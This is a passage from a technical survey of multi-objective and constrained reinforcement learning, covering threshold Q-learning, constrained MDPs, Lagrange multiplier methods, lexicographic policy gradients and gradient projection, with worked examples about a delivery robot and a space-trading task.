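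Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, showed that when rewards are random and the threshold is on the average, the state should include the total reward the agent could expect so far, not the total it received. For example, if the first toll is 0 or 12 dollars with equal probability and the budget is 10 dollars on average, a driver who counts actual payments may spend another 10 dollars after a free first stretch and nothing more after an expensive one, which averages $6 + 5 = 11$ dollars. A driver who counts the expected 6 dollars may spend 4 more in either case, which averages 10. In Space Traders even this total doesn't help, because the expected success reward on arrival at B is zero for every route. The agents that Ding and colleagues trained did track it and still settled on the wrong policy.

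### Thresholds that change, and thresholds as an input

Other proposals change how the designer sets the thresholds rather than changing the state. Tercan and Prabhu report that Hayes, Howley and Mannion (2020) adjust the thresholds during training, based on the performance the agent has reached so far. Hayes, Howley and Mannion developed the method for problems with several agents, where the number of thresholds to set grows quickly. It saves the designer from guessing a threshold that the agent can't reach. But the threshold then reflects the agent's performance rather than the designer's requirement, which is a drawback if the 0.95 came from the number of robots the operator can rescue. The method is also a heuristic, and the state still lacks the history.

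Threshold methods usually train a separate agent for each combination of thresholds, so two objectives with ten possible thresholds each would take 100 training runs. Dornheim's generalized thresholded lexicographic ordering (gTLO) instead trains a neural network that receives the thresholds as input along with the state, and learns the policies for all combinations together. What it learns for one combination can help with others, and the operator can change a threshold after training. Dornheim cites an earlier result by Castelletti and colleagues, who used linear weights and found that one shared learner needed less data than separate runs once there were more than five sets of preferences.

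Dornheim tested gTLO on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with images as input, and on controlling the force that holds a metal sheet in place while a press shapes it, and describes the results as promising. However, the method still uses Q-values and thresholds in each state, and Dornheim considers only tasks that end after a limited time. Giving the network thresholds as input lets the designer choose from more policies, but it adds no information about past rewards or other episodes.

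### Information about other episodes

Ding and colleagues tried three ways of getting the agent to find the best policy in Space Traders. They changed the rewards, gave the agent statistics about all its episodes, or had it choose a complete policy at the start. These are the numbers of runs, out of 20, that ended with the best policy:

| Method | Constant step size | Step size falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
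| Expected reward so far in the state | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with a penalty for failed flights | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics about all episodes | 15 | 20 |
| Choice between nine complete policies | 14 | 20 |

The new rewards gave −1 on the first objective for a failed flight, so the threshold changed from 0.88 to 0.76. After a direct outward flight, the expected reward so far is now −0.1 instead of 0, so the state at B reflects the risk already taken. A direct return then scores $-0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7$, which is below the threshold, and the agent correctly flies back indirectly. But this depends on when the penalty comes. When Ding and colleagues put an extra state between the direct flight and its failure, the expected reward so far at B was zero again, and none of the 20 runs found the best policy.

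For the statistical method, the agent estimates how often its episodes pass through a state and what return it gets in the others. It judges an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$U(a) = p\,\big(P + Q(s,a)\big) + (1-p)\,E,$$

where $p$ is the proportion of episodes that visit $s$, $P$ is the average reward received before $s$, and $E$ is the average return of the episodes that don't visit $s$. After direct outward flights $p$ is 0.9, and the missing ships contribute nothing, so a direct return scores 0.81 and an indirect one 0.9. The agent can now see that only the indirect return meets the threshold.

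Ding and colleagues then swapped the travel times of the two flights, so that flying out indirectly and back directly became the best policy. With a falling step size, all 20 runs produced the opposite policy. A ship that always flies out indirectly would always reach B, but the statistics included exploratory flights, on which some ships disappeared before getting there. If only 95% of training episodes reach B, a direct return scores $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ and seems to miss the threshold. Collecting the statistics separately, without exploration, didn't solve the problem either.

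Choosing a complete policy at the start avoids decisions in individual states, so the remaining errors at a constant step size must come from noise. But with three actions there are nine deterministic policies for two states, 59,049 for ten states and about 3.5 billion for twenty, which makes the method impractical for larger problems. Ding and colleagues used it only to separate the two causes of failure. For larger problems, they suggest learning the full distribution of returns instead of only the average, or adjusting the parameters of a policy directly, as Tercan and Prabhu do with their projection method. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly can evaluate it from the start of the task, where the designer's threshold applies. However, most of them produce policies that choose some actions at random, and some applications need a deterministic policy.

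## Thresholds without a ranking: constrained decision processes

Threshold Q-learning fails in Space Traders because it applies the threshold at planet B, although the designer set it for the whole trip. A constrained Markov decision process applies every threshold to the average return over all episodes, measured from the start of the task. It maximises one objective and requires each of the others only to reach its threshold, without ranking them. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

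The definition in Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, starts from an ordinary decision process with a reward $r$ and a probability distribution $\rho$ over starting states. It adds $m$ further rewards $c_1, \dots, c_m$ with thresholds $b_1, \dots, b_m$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(\rho) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_i}^\pi(\rho) \ge b_i \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m,$$

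where $V^\pi(\rho)$ is the expected return averaged over the starting states. That average can hide a lot. If half of the robot's shifts start at a depot from which the battery always lasts, and half at one from which it lasts 90% of the time, the policy meets a threshold of 0.95 but misses it by five percentage points whenever it starts from the second depot. A designer who minds this can add a constraint for each depot.

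Limits of this kind are common in engineering. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) gives the example of a communication network that guarantees its users a minimum bandwidth and a maximum fraction of lost data. The operator has promised both, so it does not need to rank them.

### Counting visits

As *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out, dynamic programming doesn't in general work under constraints. Linear programming does, if we describe a policy by how often it uses each action in each state:

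$$\mu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The expected return for any reward $c$ is then $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. This is linear in $\mu$, so the objective and all the thresholds are linear too. The numbers can't be chosen freely, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, write this condition as

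$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s'.$$

Standard software can find the best nonnegative $\mu$ that satisfies these equations and the thresholds. Under the resulting policy, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$.

Space Traders is small enough to show the result. There is no discounting, and each trip starts at planet A, so the three numbers for A add up to 1. The three numbers for B add up to the proportion of ships that arrive there, which depends on the numbers for A. With the same requirement of 88% as before, the best solution has these entries, and all the others are zero:

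| Planet | Choice | Uses per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | Teleport | 0.80 |
| A | Indirect | 0.20 |
| B | Indirect | 0.88 |

The ship therefore teleports out on 80% of its trips, flies out indirectly on the other 20%, and always flies home indirectly. It completes $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 = 0.88$ of its trips in an average time of 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy. The equation for planet B accounts for the ships that never arrived, information that threshold Q-learning lacked.

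However, the linear program needs the transition probabilities and has a variable for every pair of state and action. An agent cannot use it if the agent has to learn how its environment works or has too many states to list.

### Why the best policy is random

With a single reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but adding a threshold removes this guarantee. The value vectors of all policies, including random ones, form a convex region whose corners are the values of deterministic policies. Without a threshold, the best value is at a corner. A threshold cuts off part of the region, and the best remaining point is usually where the cut crosses an edge between two corners. To reach that point, the agent has to mix the two deterministic policies at those corners. Mannor and Shimkin note that the 1998 algorithm of Gabor and colleagues searches for the best deterministic policy,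 so it can miss the best policy overall.

The amount of randomness needed is small. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. For a finite problem, this follows from counting the variables in a linear program. A linear program that has a solution has one with no more nonzero variables than equations, and here there is one equation for each state and one for each threshold. Each state the agent visits needs at least one nonzero variable, which leaves at most $M$ for extra actions. With one threshold, the agent needs to choose at random in at most one state, which in Space Traders is planet A.

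For the delivery robot, we can treat the start of the shift as the only state and the policies A, B and C as its three actions. If the robot follows A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, the battery lasts with probability $0.99p + 0.80(1-p)$. This equals 0.95 when $p = 15/19$, or about 79%. The average number of parcels is then

$$\tfrac{15}{19} \times 6 + \tfrac{4}{19} \times 14 \approx 7.68,$$

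compared with 7 for policy B. The best policy under the constraint therefore never uses B.

The robot tosses its coin once per shift, but a policy that chooses at random in some state may have to toss again at every visit, perhaps infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz also describe optimal policies that make no more random choices in any run than there are constraints. These results assume discounting. According to *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, if the agent maximises its average reward per step instead, the best policy may have to change over time as well as being random.

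### One shift in five

The earlier objection to picking policies at random applies here too. The robot follows C on about a fifth of its shifts. C strands it one time in five, and those shifts account for 84% of strandings. In their paper on the augmented Lagrangian method, Lu and colleagues warn that relying on a mixture can be dangerous, because the policy drawn may violate the constraints badly.

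Someone who accepts a limit on the average can reply that the operator pays only for stranded robots, whatever policy they followed. Over 1,000 shifts, the mixture leads to 7,684 parcels and about 50 strandings, which is the number the operator agreed to, while B leads to 7,000 parcels and about 40 strandings. B's results also vary from shift to shift with the traffic and the weather, and the coin only adds another source of chance. An operator with 19 robots doesn't need the coin, since 15 of them can follow A each day while 4 follow C.

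This reply is convincing if the harm is proportional to the number of strandings and falls on the operator, but much less so if it falls on whoever is near the robot that day. Once the coin has selected C, everyone knows before the shift begins that the risk is 20%, and yesterday's risk of 1% does little to reassure them. An average over runs is also the wrong thing to limit when the requirement applies to each run separately, as it does for the patient who cares about the outcome of one treatment.

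A designer who does not want the policy to flip a coin can require a deterministic policy and get B. But requiring a single action in each state is not a linear condition, so the linear program then needs yes-or-no variables, which generally make it much harder to solve.

### A price for missing the threshold

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can use a Lagrange multiplier instead. For the robot, the Lagrangian is

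$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_{\text{parcels}}^\pi + \lambda\,\big(V_{\text{battery}}^\pi - 0.95\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ this is a weighted sum, apart from a constant, so ordinary Q-learning can maximise it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. After each round of learning, the algorithm adjusts it by

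$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(V_{\text{battery}}^\pi - 0.95)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the battery misses its threshold and falls while it exceeds it. The designer no longer has to guess the weight. (Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, also search for a weight automatically, in order to keep the probability of a disaster below a limit.)

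But for the robot's three policies no weight selects B, and the best mixture isn't a single policy at all. It may seem odd that adjusting a weight could help. To see why it does, let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves. For every $\lambda$, this is at least as large as the number of parcels under any policy that meets the threshold, because for such a policy the second term can't be negative. The lowest value of $d(\lambda)$ therefore gives the tightest upper bound. The robot's policies score

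$$A: 6 + 0.04\lambda, \qquad B: 7 + 0.01\lambda, \qquad C: 14 - 0.15\lambda.$$

As with the fixed weights, the best policy changes from C to A at about 42.1. The highest score reaches its minimum there, at 7.68. The mixture of A and C achieves exactly this value, so the bound is tight.

The difference between the bound and the best achievable value is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that it is zero for constrained decision processes in general, assuming that rewards are bounded and that some policy exceeds every threshold by a positive margin (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because expected returns are not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities, and gaps are common in such problems. The proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies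 gives the visit frequencies of a third policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, so the gap is zero. For the robot, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers the best average from 14 parcels to 6 along a straight line. If the robot had to pick one policy and stay with it, the best it could do at 0.95 would be B's 7 parcels, and there would be a gap of 0.68.

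Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, with a small gap that depends on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the action probabilities changes the visit frequencies by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The result also requires a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can take any value in a range and the policy must handle the worst case. The gap in this example is positive and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

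### Why the multiplier keeps moving

Zero duality gap means that the multiplier method can find the best value, but the method may not identify the best policy. At $\lambda = 42.1$, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same score, so the Lagrangian does not distinguish the 15-to-4 mixture from the rest.

Suppose the robot always switches to the best policy for the current multiplier, which starts at 40, and the step size is 100. A round with C raises $\lambda$ by 15 and a round with A lowers it by 4. The multiplier rises from 40 to 55, falls to 51, 47, 43 and 39, rises to 54, and so on. After 19 rounds it is back at 40, and the robot has followed A 15 times and C 4 times. Together, these rounds form the optimal mixture of A and C, but each round uses only one of them. Smaller steps slow the cycle but don't stop it. If training ends in a round with C, the operator gets a robot with a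 reliability of 0.80.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same behaviour with two constraints. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. From the middle it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem. But with weights of 1 on both regions, every policy earns the same total, and any other pair of weights makes the agent neglect at least one region. The optimal multipliers therefore give no information about the optimal policy.

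Most practical algorithms adjust the policy gradually instead of computing a new best policy for each multiplier, so the policy lags behind the multiplier. In one run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier passed the critical value about 8,000 rollouts before the policy switched, so the multiplier overshot and the violations lasted longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the policy violates the constraint if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if it reacts too strongly. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control engineering, adding terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing. This reduces the overshoot, but it can't make a robot that always picks the best single policy settle on a mixture of policies.

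Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adding the multiplier $\lambda$ to the state, learning a policy for every value of $\lambda$, and continuing to update $\lambda$ after training. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the thresholds with probability one, and that the main reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The multiplier reflects past shortfalls. With a step size of 20, each stranding would raise the robot's multiplier by 19 and each successful shift would lower it by 1, so the robot would be careful after a stranding and take more risks after a long run of good shifts. An operator may find this easier to accept than a coin toss, although the long-run proportion of risky shifts is the same. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met their requirements over 200,000 steps.

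### Guarantees for the final policy

The usual guarantees for multiplier methods cover the average of all the policies the algorithm goes through. To use that average, an engineer has to store every policy and pick one at random for each run. In practice, engineers deploy the last policy, which the guarantees don't cover. Researchers have recently tried to prove guarantees for this last policy, called the last iterate.

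The October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues adds a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out (an entropy bonus) and a small penalty on large multipliers. With the bonus, there is exactly one best policy for each $\lambda$, and it changes smoothly with $\lambda$. Suppose the robot chooses each policy with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/0.1}$. At a multiplier of about 42.8, it follows A on 75% of shifts, C on 20% and B on 4%. Its reliability is then 0.95, which exactly meets the threshold, so the multiplier can stay at this value. The robot delivers 7.67 parcels, almost as many as with the best mixture.

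Lu and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and of every threshold after about $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about 11 times as much computation. An earlier method for tasks of fixed length also avoided assuming that every state can be a starting state, but it needed about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ evaluations, so halving the error took about a thousand times as much computation. The proof by Lu and colleagues requires Slater's condition, and its main version assumes exact knowledge of each policy's values. In a test with two actions, where the best policy takes one of them 70% of the time, their algorithm converged while a standard multiplier method kept oscillating. It also did well in two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states, but they have yet to test it on large problems.

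Their May 2026 paper instead adds a quadratic penalty for missing a threshold. Its bound is weaker, about $1/\varepsilon^6$, but the method works with neural networks, and on simulated robot control tasks it performed about as well as heavily engineered alternatives. Washim Mondal and Vaneet Aggarwal's *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) covers a wider range of policies. According to Lu and colleagues, it allows only one constraint and relies on a technical condition that fails for some common types of policy.

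The final policy is still random. It sends the robot out with C on a fifth of its shifts, so anyone who objected to the mixture will object to this too. But the engineer stores one policy instead of thousands, and its quality doesn't depend on when training stopped. In a task with many decisions, a policy that chooses at random at each step also has an advantage over a mixture, which uses one policy for the whole episode, because the effects of its random choices can average out within the episode.

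### When the thresholds conflict

The ranking matters only when no policy can meet all the thresholds, and the constrained problem then has no solution. Suppose the operator requires a reliability of 0.95 and an average of ten parcels, and otherwise wants as little tyre wear as possible. At a reliability of 0.95 the robot can deliver at most 7.68 parcels on average, so no policy can meet both requirements.

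A multiplier method doesn't report this. Both multipliers grow without limit, and tyre wear soon counts for nothing. With equal step sizes, the average over the rounds approaches the compromise with the smallest sum of squared shortfalls, which depends on the units. If the designer measures reliability as a fraction, the robot ends up with ten parcels and a reliability of about 0.895. If the designer measures it in percentage points, it ends up with about eight parcels and 94%. A choice of units has settled what the robot gives up. A ranking lets the designer decide this instead. (Multipliers can be adapted to respect a ranking, but they need extra rules for it.)

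Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer can solve a ranked problem with $K$ objectives as a series of about $K$ constrained ones. The task is to find how many of the thresholds, counting from the top, the agent can meet together:

1. Maximise the first objective without constraints. If the result reaches its threshold, turn that threshold into a constraint.
2. Maximise the second objective under this constraint, and compare the result with the second threshold.
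3. Continue down the ranking until an objective misses its threshold or only the last objective remains. In the latter case, maximise it under all the constraints.

With the battery ranked first, the robot's best reliability is 0.99, which meets its threshold. The best average under the battery constraint is 7.68 parcels, which is below the threshold of ten, so the robot follows the 15-to-4 mixture of A and C. With parcels ranked first, the best average is 14, which meets the threshold. The best reliability with an average of at least ten parcels is then 0.895, which the robot achieves by following A and C equally often.

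Adding a constraint can never make an impossible combination possible, so a binary search also works. With 16 objectives, it finds the number of achievable thresholds in 4 checks instead of up to 15. However, each check requires solving a whole constrained learning problem, and a learner that misses a threshold may just need more training. If an objective misses its threshold, the lower-ranked objectives should still decide between policies that come equally close to it. This requires solving further problems in which that objective must stay at its maximum. No policy can then exceed the requirement, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies, although a linear program can still solve a small problem.

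## Learning the policy directly: multipliers and projected gradients

Solving a ranked problem as a series of constrained ones takes a complete training run for each threshold. Policy gradient methods can work down the ranking in a single run. The agent has a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network that turns a state into action probabilities. Training changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ from the start of the task fastest. That direction is the gradient of $J$, and the agent can estimate it from its own episodes. For objective $i$ it is

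$$\nabla J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_{i,t}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $G_{i,t}$ is the return on objective $i$ from step $t$ onwards. Actions that high returns follow become more probable. The same episodes provide a separate gradient for each objective.

This approach computes the gradient using the whole policy's performance from the start of the task, so it doesn't need the Bellman equation for the best policy, which fails in Q-learning when objectives have thresholds. In Space Traders without teleporting, let $x$ be the probability that the ship flies out directly and $y$ the probability that it flies home directly. The ship completes a share $(1-0.1x)(1-0.1y)$ of its trips. If it always flies directly, the share is 0.81, below the threshold of 0.88, so the gradient step lowers both $x$ and $y$.

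Many policy gradient methods also learn value functions, called critics, to make the gradient estimates less noisy. Each critic estimates the current policy's values for one objective. Its Bellman equation does not involve a threshold or the choice of a best action, so it holds however the objectives are ranked.

### A tolerance in place of exact ties

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms, one based on Q-values and one based on policy gradients. In the Q-value family, the agent filters actions by slack, one objective at a time, with the same small tolerance $\varepsilon$ for each. It can update its estimates by Q-learning over the remaining actions, by SARSA, or by double Q-learning, which keeps two tables for each objective to reduce overestimation.

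Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy ends the task with probability one.
- Exploration and step sizes meet the usual conditions for Q-learning.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state, on any objective.

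The last condition is the hardest to meet because, as Skalse and colleagues concede, a designer generally can't know the smallest difference in advance. Read literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, since a tie makes the smallest difference zero. But without ties, the first objective alone determines every action. The condition makes more sense if it covers only nonzero differences. The positive tolerance then closes the gap that exact ties left in Gabor and colleagues' argument.

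A weaker guarantee holds for any larger tolerance. In the long run, the agent's shortfall on each of the first two objectives is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.1 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, but there is no such bound for the third. Suppose one action has values of (1, 1, 10), which is lexicographically best, and another has (0.9995, 1.5, 0). With a tolerance of 0.001, both actions pass the first filter. The agent then chooses the second action for its higher value on the second objective and loses 10 on the third.

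### Multipliers that learn at different speeds

In the policy gradient family, suppose the policy has already reached levels $k_1, \dots, k_{i-1}$ on the higher-ranked objectives. The next problem is

$$\max_\theta J_i(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_j(\theta) \ge k_j - \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } j < i.$$

The algorithm gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, as in a constrained Markov decision process. It also relaxes the constraints by a small tolerance so that some policies strictly satisfy them, as Slater's condition requires. The tolerance shrinks to zero during training.

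A small example shows why the tolerance is necessary. Let $J_1 = -\theta^2$ and $J_2 = \theta$, so the lexicographic optimum is $\theta = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the best permitted value is $\theta = 0.01$, which requires a multiplier of 50. With a tolerance one hundredth as large, the multiplier has to reach 500. With no tolerance, the best $\theta$ for a multiplier $\lambda$ is $1/(2\lambda)$, which is never zero. Strict ranking therefore makes the multiplier grow without limit whenever the top objective has a smooth peak like this one.

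A designer could finish training on each objective before starting the next, but Skalse and colleagues found a way to run all the stages together. The policy moves fastest for the first objective, more slowly for the second, and so on down the ranking, with the multipliers adjusting at speeds in between. The ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one shrinks to zero, so the faster changes have settled by the time a slower one has much effect. With two objectives, learning rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and one multiplier, each step follows

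$$(\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla J_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla J_2.$$

This is a weighted sum of gradients whose weights change during training, so it needs little more computation than an ordinary policy gradient.

In practice, the learning rates may take a long time to separate. The proof also requires each rate to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. For rates of the form $1/t^c$, this means $0.5 < c \le 1$. With three objectives, seven different values of $c$ have to fit in this range. If they are evenly spaced, each rate is still 37% of the next faster one after a million steps. Getting a clear separation requires starting the rates far apart, which adds more settings to tune.

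Under the convergence theorem, if an algorithm finds a local or global optimum for one objective, up to some error, its ranked version finds the corresponding lexicographic optimum, again up to some error. Skalse and colleagues apply this to two common algorithms. Lexicographic A2C uses a critic to judge whether an action did better than average. It reaches a local optimum if there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and if the critics are linear functions of independent features. Lexicographic PPO also penalises large changes to the policy. It reaches a global optimum up to an error that disappears only as its two-layer networks become infinitely wide. Real networks have finite width, so in practice the theorem mostly shows that ranking the objectives doesn't make convergence harder to prove.

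### Strict ranking or thresholds

Later papers disagree about whether this method handles thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu say that it handles only strict ranking, while *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a thresholded framework. The formulas support Tercan and Prabhu. Each level $k_j$ is whatever the policy has attained, and the tolerance shrinks to zero, so the designer never sets a level above which an objective stops counting. The definition of an approximate optimum allows a shortfall on each objective, but in the theorem these shortfalls depend on what the networks can represent, and the designer doesn't choose them.

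The method would therefore teach the delivery robot policy A instead of B. A designer could probably get the thresholded order by capping $k_j$ at the threshold, but Skalse and colleagues don't propose or test this. They present strictness as an advantage for a designer who wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know what level of safety is attainable. They also warn that the agent may behave unsafely while it is learning.

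### Tests against constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues first measured how training time grows with the number of rewards, using random decision processes with 256 or 512 states and up to 16 rewards. Training time grew less than proportionally, which is encouraging, but random problems may be unusually easy. If actions rarely tie on the first reward, that reward almost determines the policy, and further rewards give the agent little more to learn.

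They then compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on tasks with a reward and a safety cost. RCPO limits the average cost. ApproPO keeps the average reward and cost within set bounds. An actor-critic method by Yinlam Chow and colleagues limits the probability of a high cost. The ranked algorithms had to minimise cost first and then maximise reward. Each algorithm ran ten times per task.

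In the first task, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost outside a safe region. All the algorithms except Chow's learned fairly safe behaviour. Of the safe algorithms, the ranked one with Q-values earned the most reward, but the two ranked policy gradient algorithms earned the least, because they reduced the cost further. In the second task, an agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares, and a random push moves it off course one time in ten. The ranked policy gradient algorithms earned the most reward in this task, with safety similar to that of RCPO and Chow's method. The ranked algorithm with Q-values was the safest, but it earned no reward.

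The third task was to drive a car through a busy crossing, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random. Skalse and colleagues say that the ranked algorithms "fail gracefully" because they still improved the reward. A designer who ranks avoiding collisions first would probably disagree, since the car learned to reach its destination without learning to avoid crashes.

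The comparison also isn't entirely like for like, because the constrained methods stop reducing the cost once they meet their limits. Their results therefore depend on the limits that Skalse and colleagues set.

### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Instead of using multipliers, an agent can improve the highest-ranked objective that still misses its threshold, moving only in directions that don't harm the objectives above it. Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya introduced a related method in 2008 for one main objective with several unranked constraints. As Tercan and Prabhu describe it, the agent takes the gradient of the main objective and projects it onto a half-space for each violated constraint, made up of all directions within 90 degrees of that constraint's gradient. A very small step in such a direction doesn't reduce the constrained quantity. A correction then improves the violated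 constraints. If no suitable direction exists, the method ignores the most violated constraints until one does, which would be unacceptable if those constraints ranked highest.

Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the gradient to protect and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient to follow. If the two make an angle of more than 90 degrees, projection onto the half-space removes the part of $\mathbf{g}$ that points against $\mathbf{a}$:

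$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{g} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{|\mathbf{a}|^2}\,\mathbf{a}.$$

Suppose the ship in Space Traders has reached $x = y = 0.6$. It completes $0.94^2 = 0.8836$ of its trips, just above the threshold, in an average time of 16.3. The gradient of the completed share is $\mathbf{a} = (-0.094, -0.094)$, and the gradient for saving time is $\mathbf{g} = (7.37, 1.97)$. Following $\mathbf{g}$ would make both flights riskier. Here $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ is about −0.879 and $|\mathbf{a}|^2$ is about 0.0177, so

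$$\mathbf{u} \approx (7.37, 1.97) + 49.7 \times (-0.094, -0.094) \approx (2.70, -2.70).$$

The ship should fly out directly more often and fly home directly less often, which moves it toward the good policy that threshold Q-learning missed. A step of 0.1 gives $x = 0.87$ and $y = 0.33$ and cuts the average time to 14.8, but the completed share drops slightly, to 0.8829. Because the completed share is a curved function, this direction avoids lowering it only for infinitely small steps. If the share had started exactly at the threshold, it would now be below it.

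### A narrower cone of directions

The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm of Tercan and Prabhu deals with this by replacing the half-space with a cone. The cone contains the directions that make an angle of at most $90° - \Delta$ with $\mathbf{a}$, where the designer chooses $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0$ it is the half-space again. A larger $\Delta$ keeps the step closer to $\mathbf{a}$, so the protected objective usually rises a little. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and $\mathbf{g}$ lies outside the cone, the projection is

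$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\cos\Delta\,\sin(\Delta+\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\left(\mathbf{g} + \frac{|\mathbf{g}|}{|\mathbf{a}|}\big(\sin\varphi\tan\Delta - \cos\varphi\big)\,\mathbf{a}\right).$$

For the ship, $\varphi$ is about 150 degrees. With $\Delta = 10°$ the direction becomes $(1.50, -2.14)$. The same step of 0.1 now raises the completed share to 0.889 and lowers the average time to 15.6. The ship saves less time per step but moves away from the threshold.

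At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. Find the highest-ranked objective that is below its threshold. If there is none, take the last objective.
2. Project its gradient onto the cone of each higher-ranked objective in turn.
3. Check that the result lies in all of these cones. If it does, take a step in that direction. Otherwise stop.

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, no higher-ranked objective falls, and the current one rises until it reaches its maximum or no direction lies within all the cones. The proof assumes that every objective is a concave and smooth function of the parameters, meaning that it has no separate local peaks and its gradient changes only gradually. With two objectives, the largest safe step is proportional to $\sin\Delta$. It is therefore zero for a half-space, which agrees with the small loss in the ship's example. The proof also gives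 a bound on the time needed to reach the first threshold, which is inversely proportional to the gap between the threshold and the highest attainable value.

Expected return is generally not a concave function of a neural network's weights, and the agent has only noisy estimates of the gradients. The guarantee therefore does not cover the algorithm's use in reinforcement learning, although it does support the algorithm's design.

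The cone can also be too restrictive, since it often pushes a higher-ranked objective well above its threshold. To reduce this effect, the designer can turn off the protection for an objective while it exceeds its threshold by some buffer. In a test with two quadratic functions and a threshold of −0.5 on the first, the basic algorithm ended with values of −0.450 and −0.580, and the modified one ended with −0.496 and −0.554. The modified algorithm let the first function fall closer to its threshold to improve the second, but its path zigzagged because it repeatedly let the first function fall too far and then had to raise it again.

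### Mazes and a tree of fruit

Tercan and Prabhu combined the projection with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, and tested it on two mazes of a kind that threshold Q-learning can't solve. In the first maze, the agent had to avoid bad tiles first and save time second, so the top objective gave rewards along the way. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In the second maze, the agent had to reach the goal first and avoid bad tiles second, and four of ten runs succeeded. In one successful run, the agent temporarily reached the goal less often after it began to learn about the tiles, then improved on both objectives.

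These results show that the method can find policies that threshold Q-learning misses, but it is unreliable even in very small mazes. A designer can train several policies, test each one, and keep a good one. At a success rate of 40%, five runs produce at least one good policy about 92% of the time, though five runs could take a lot of computing time on a large problem.

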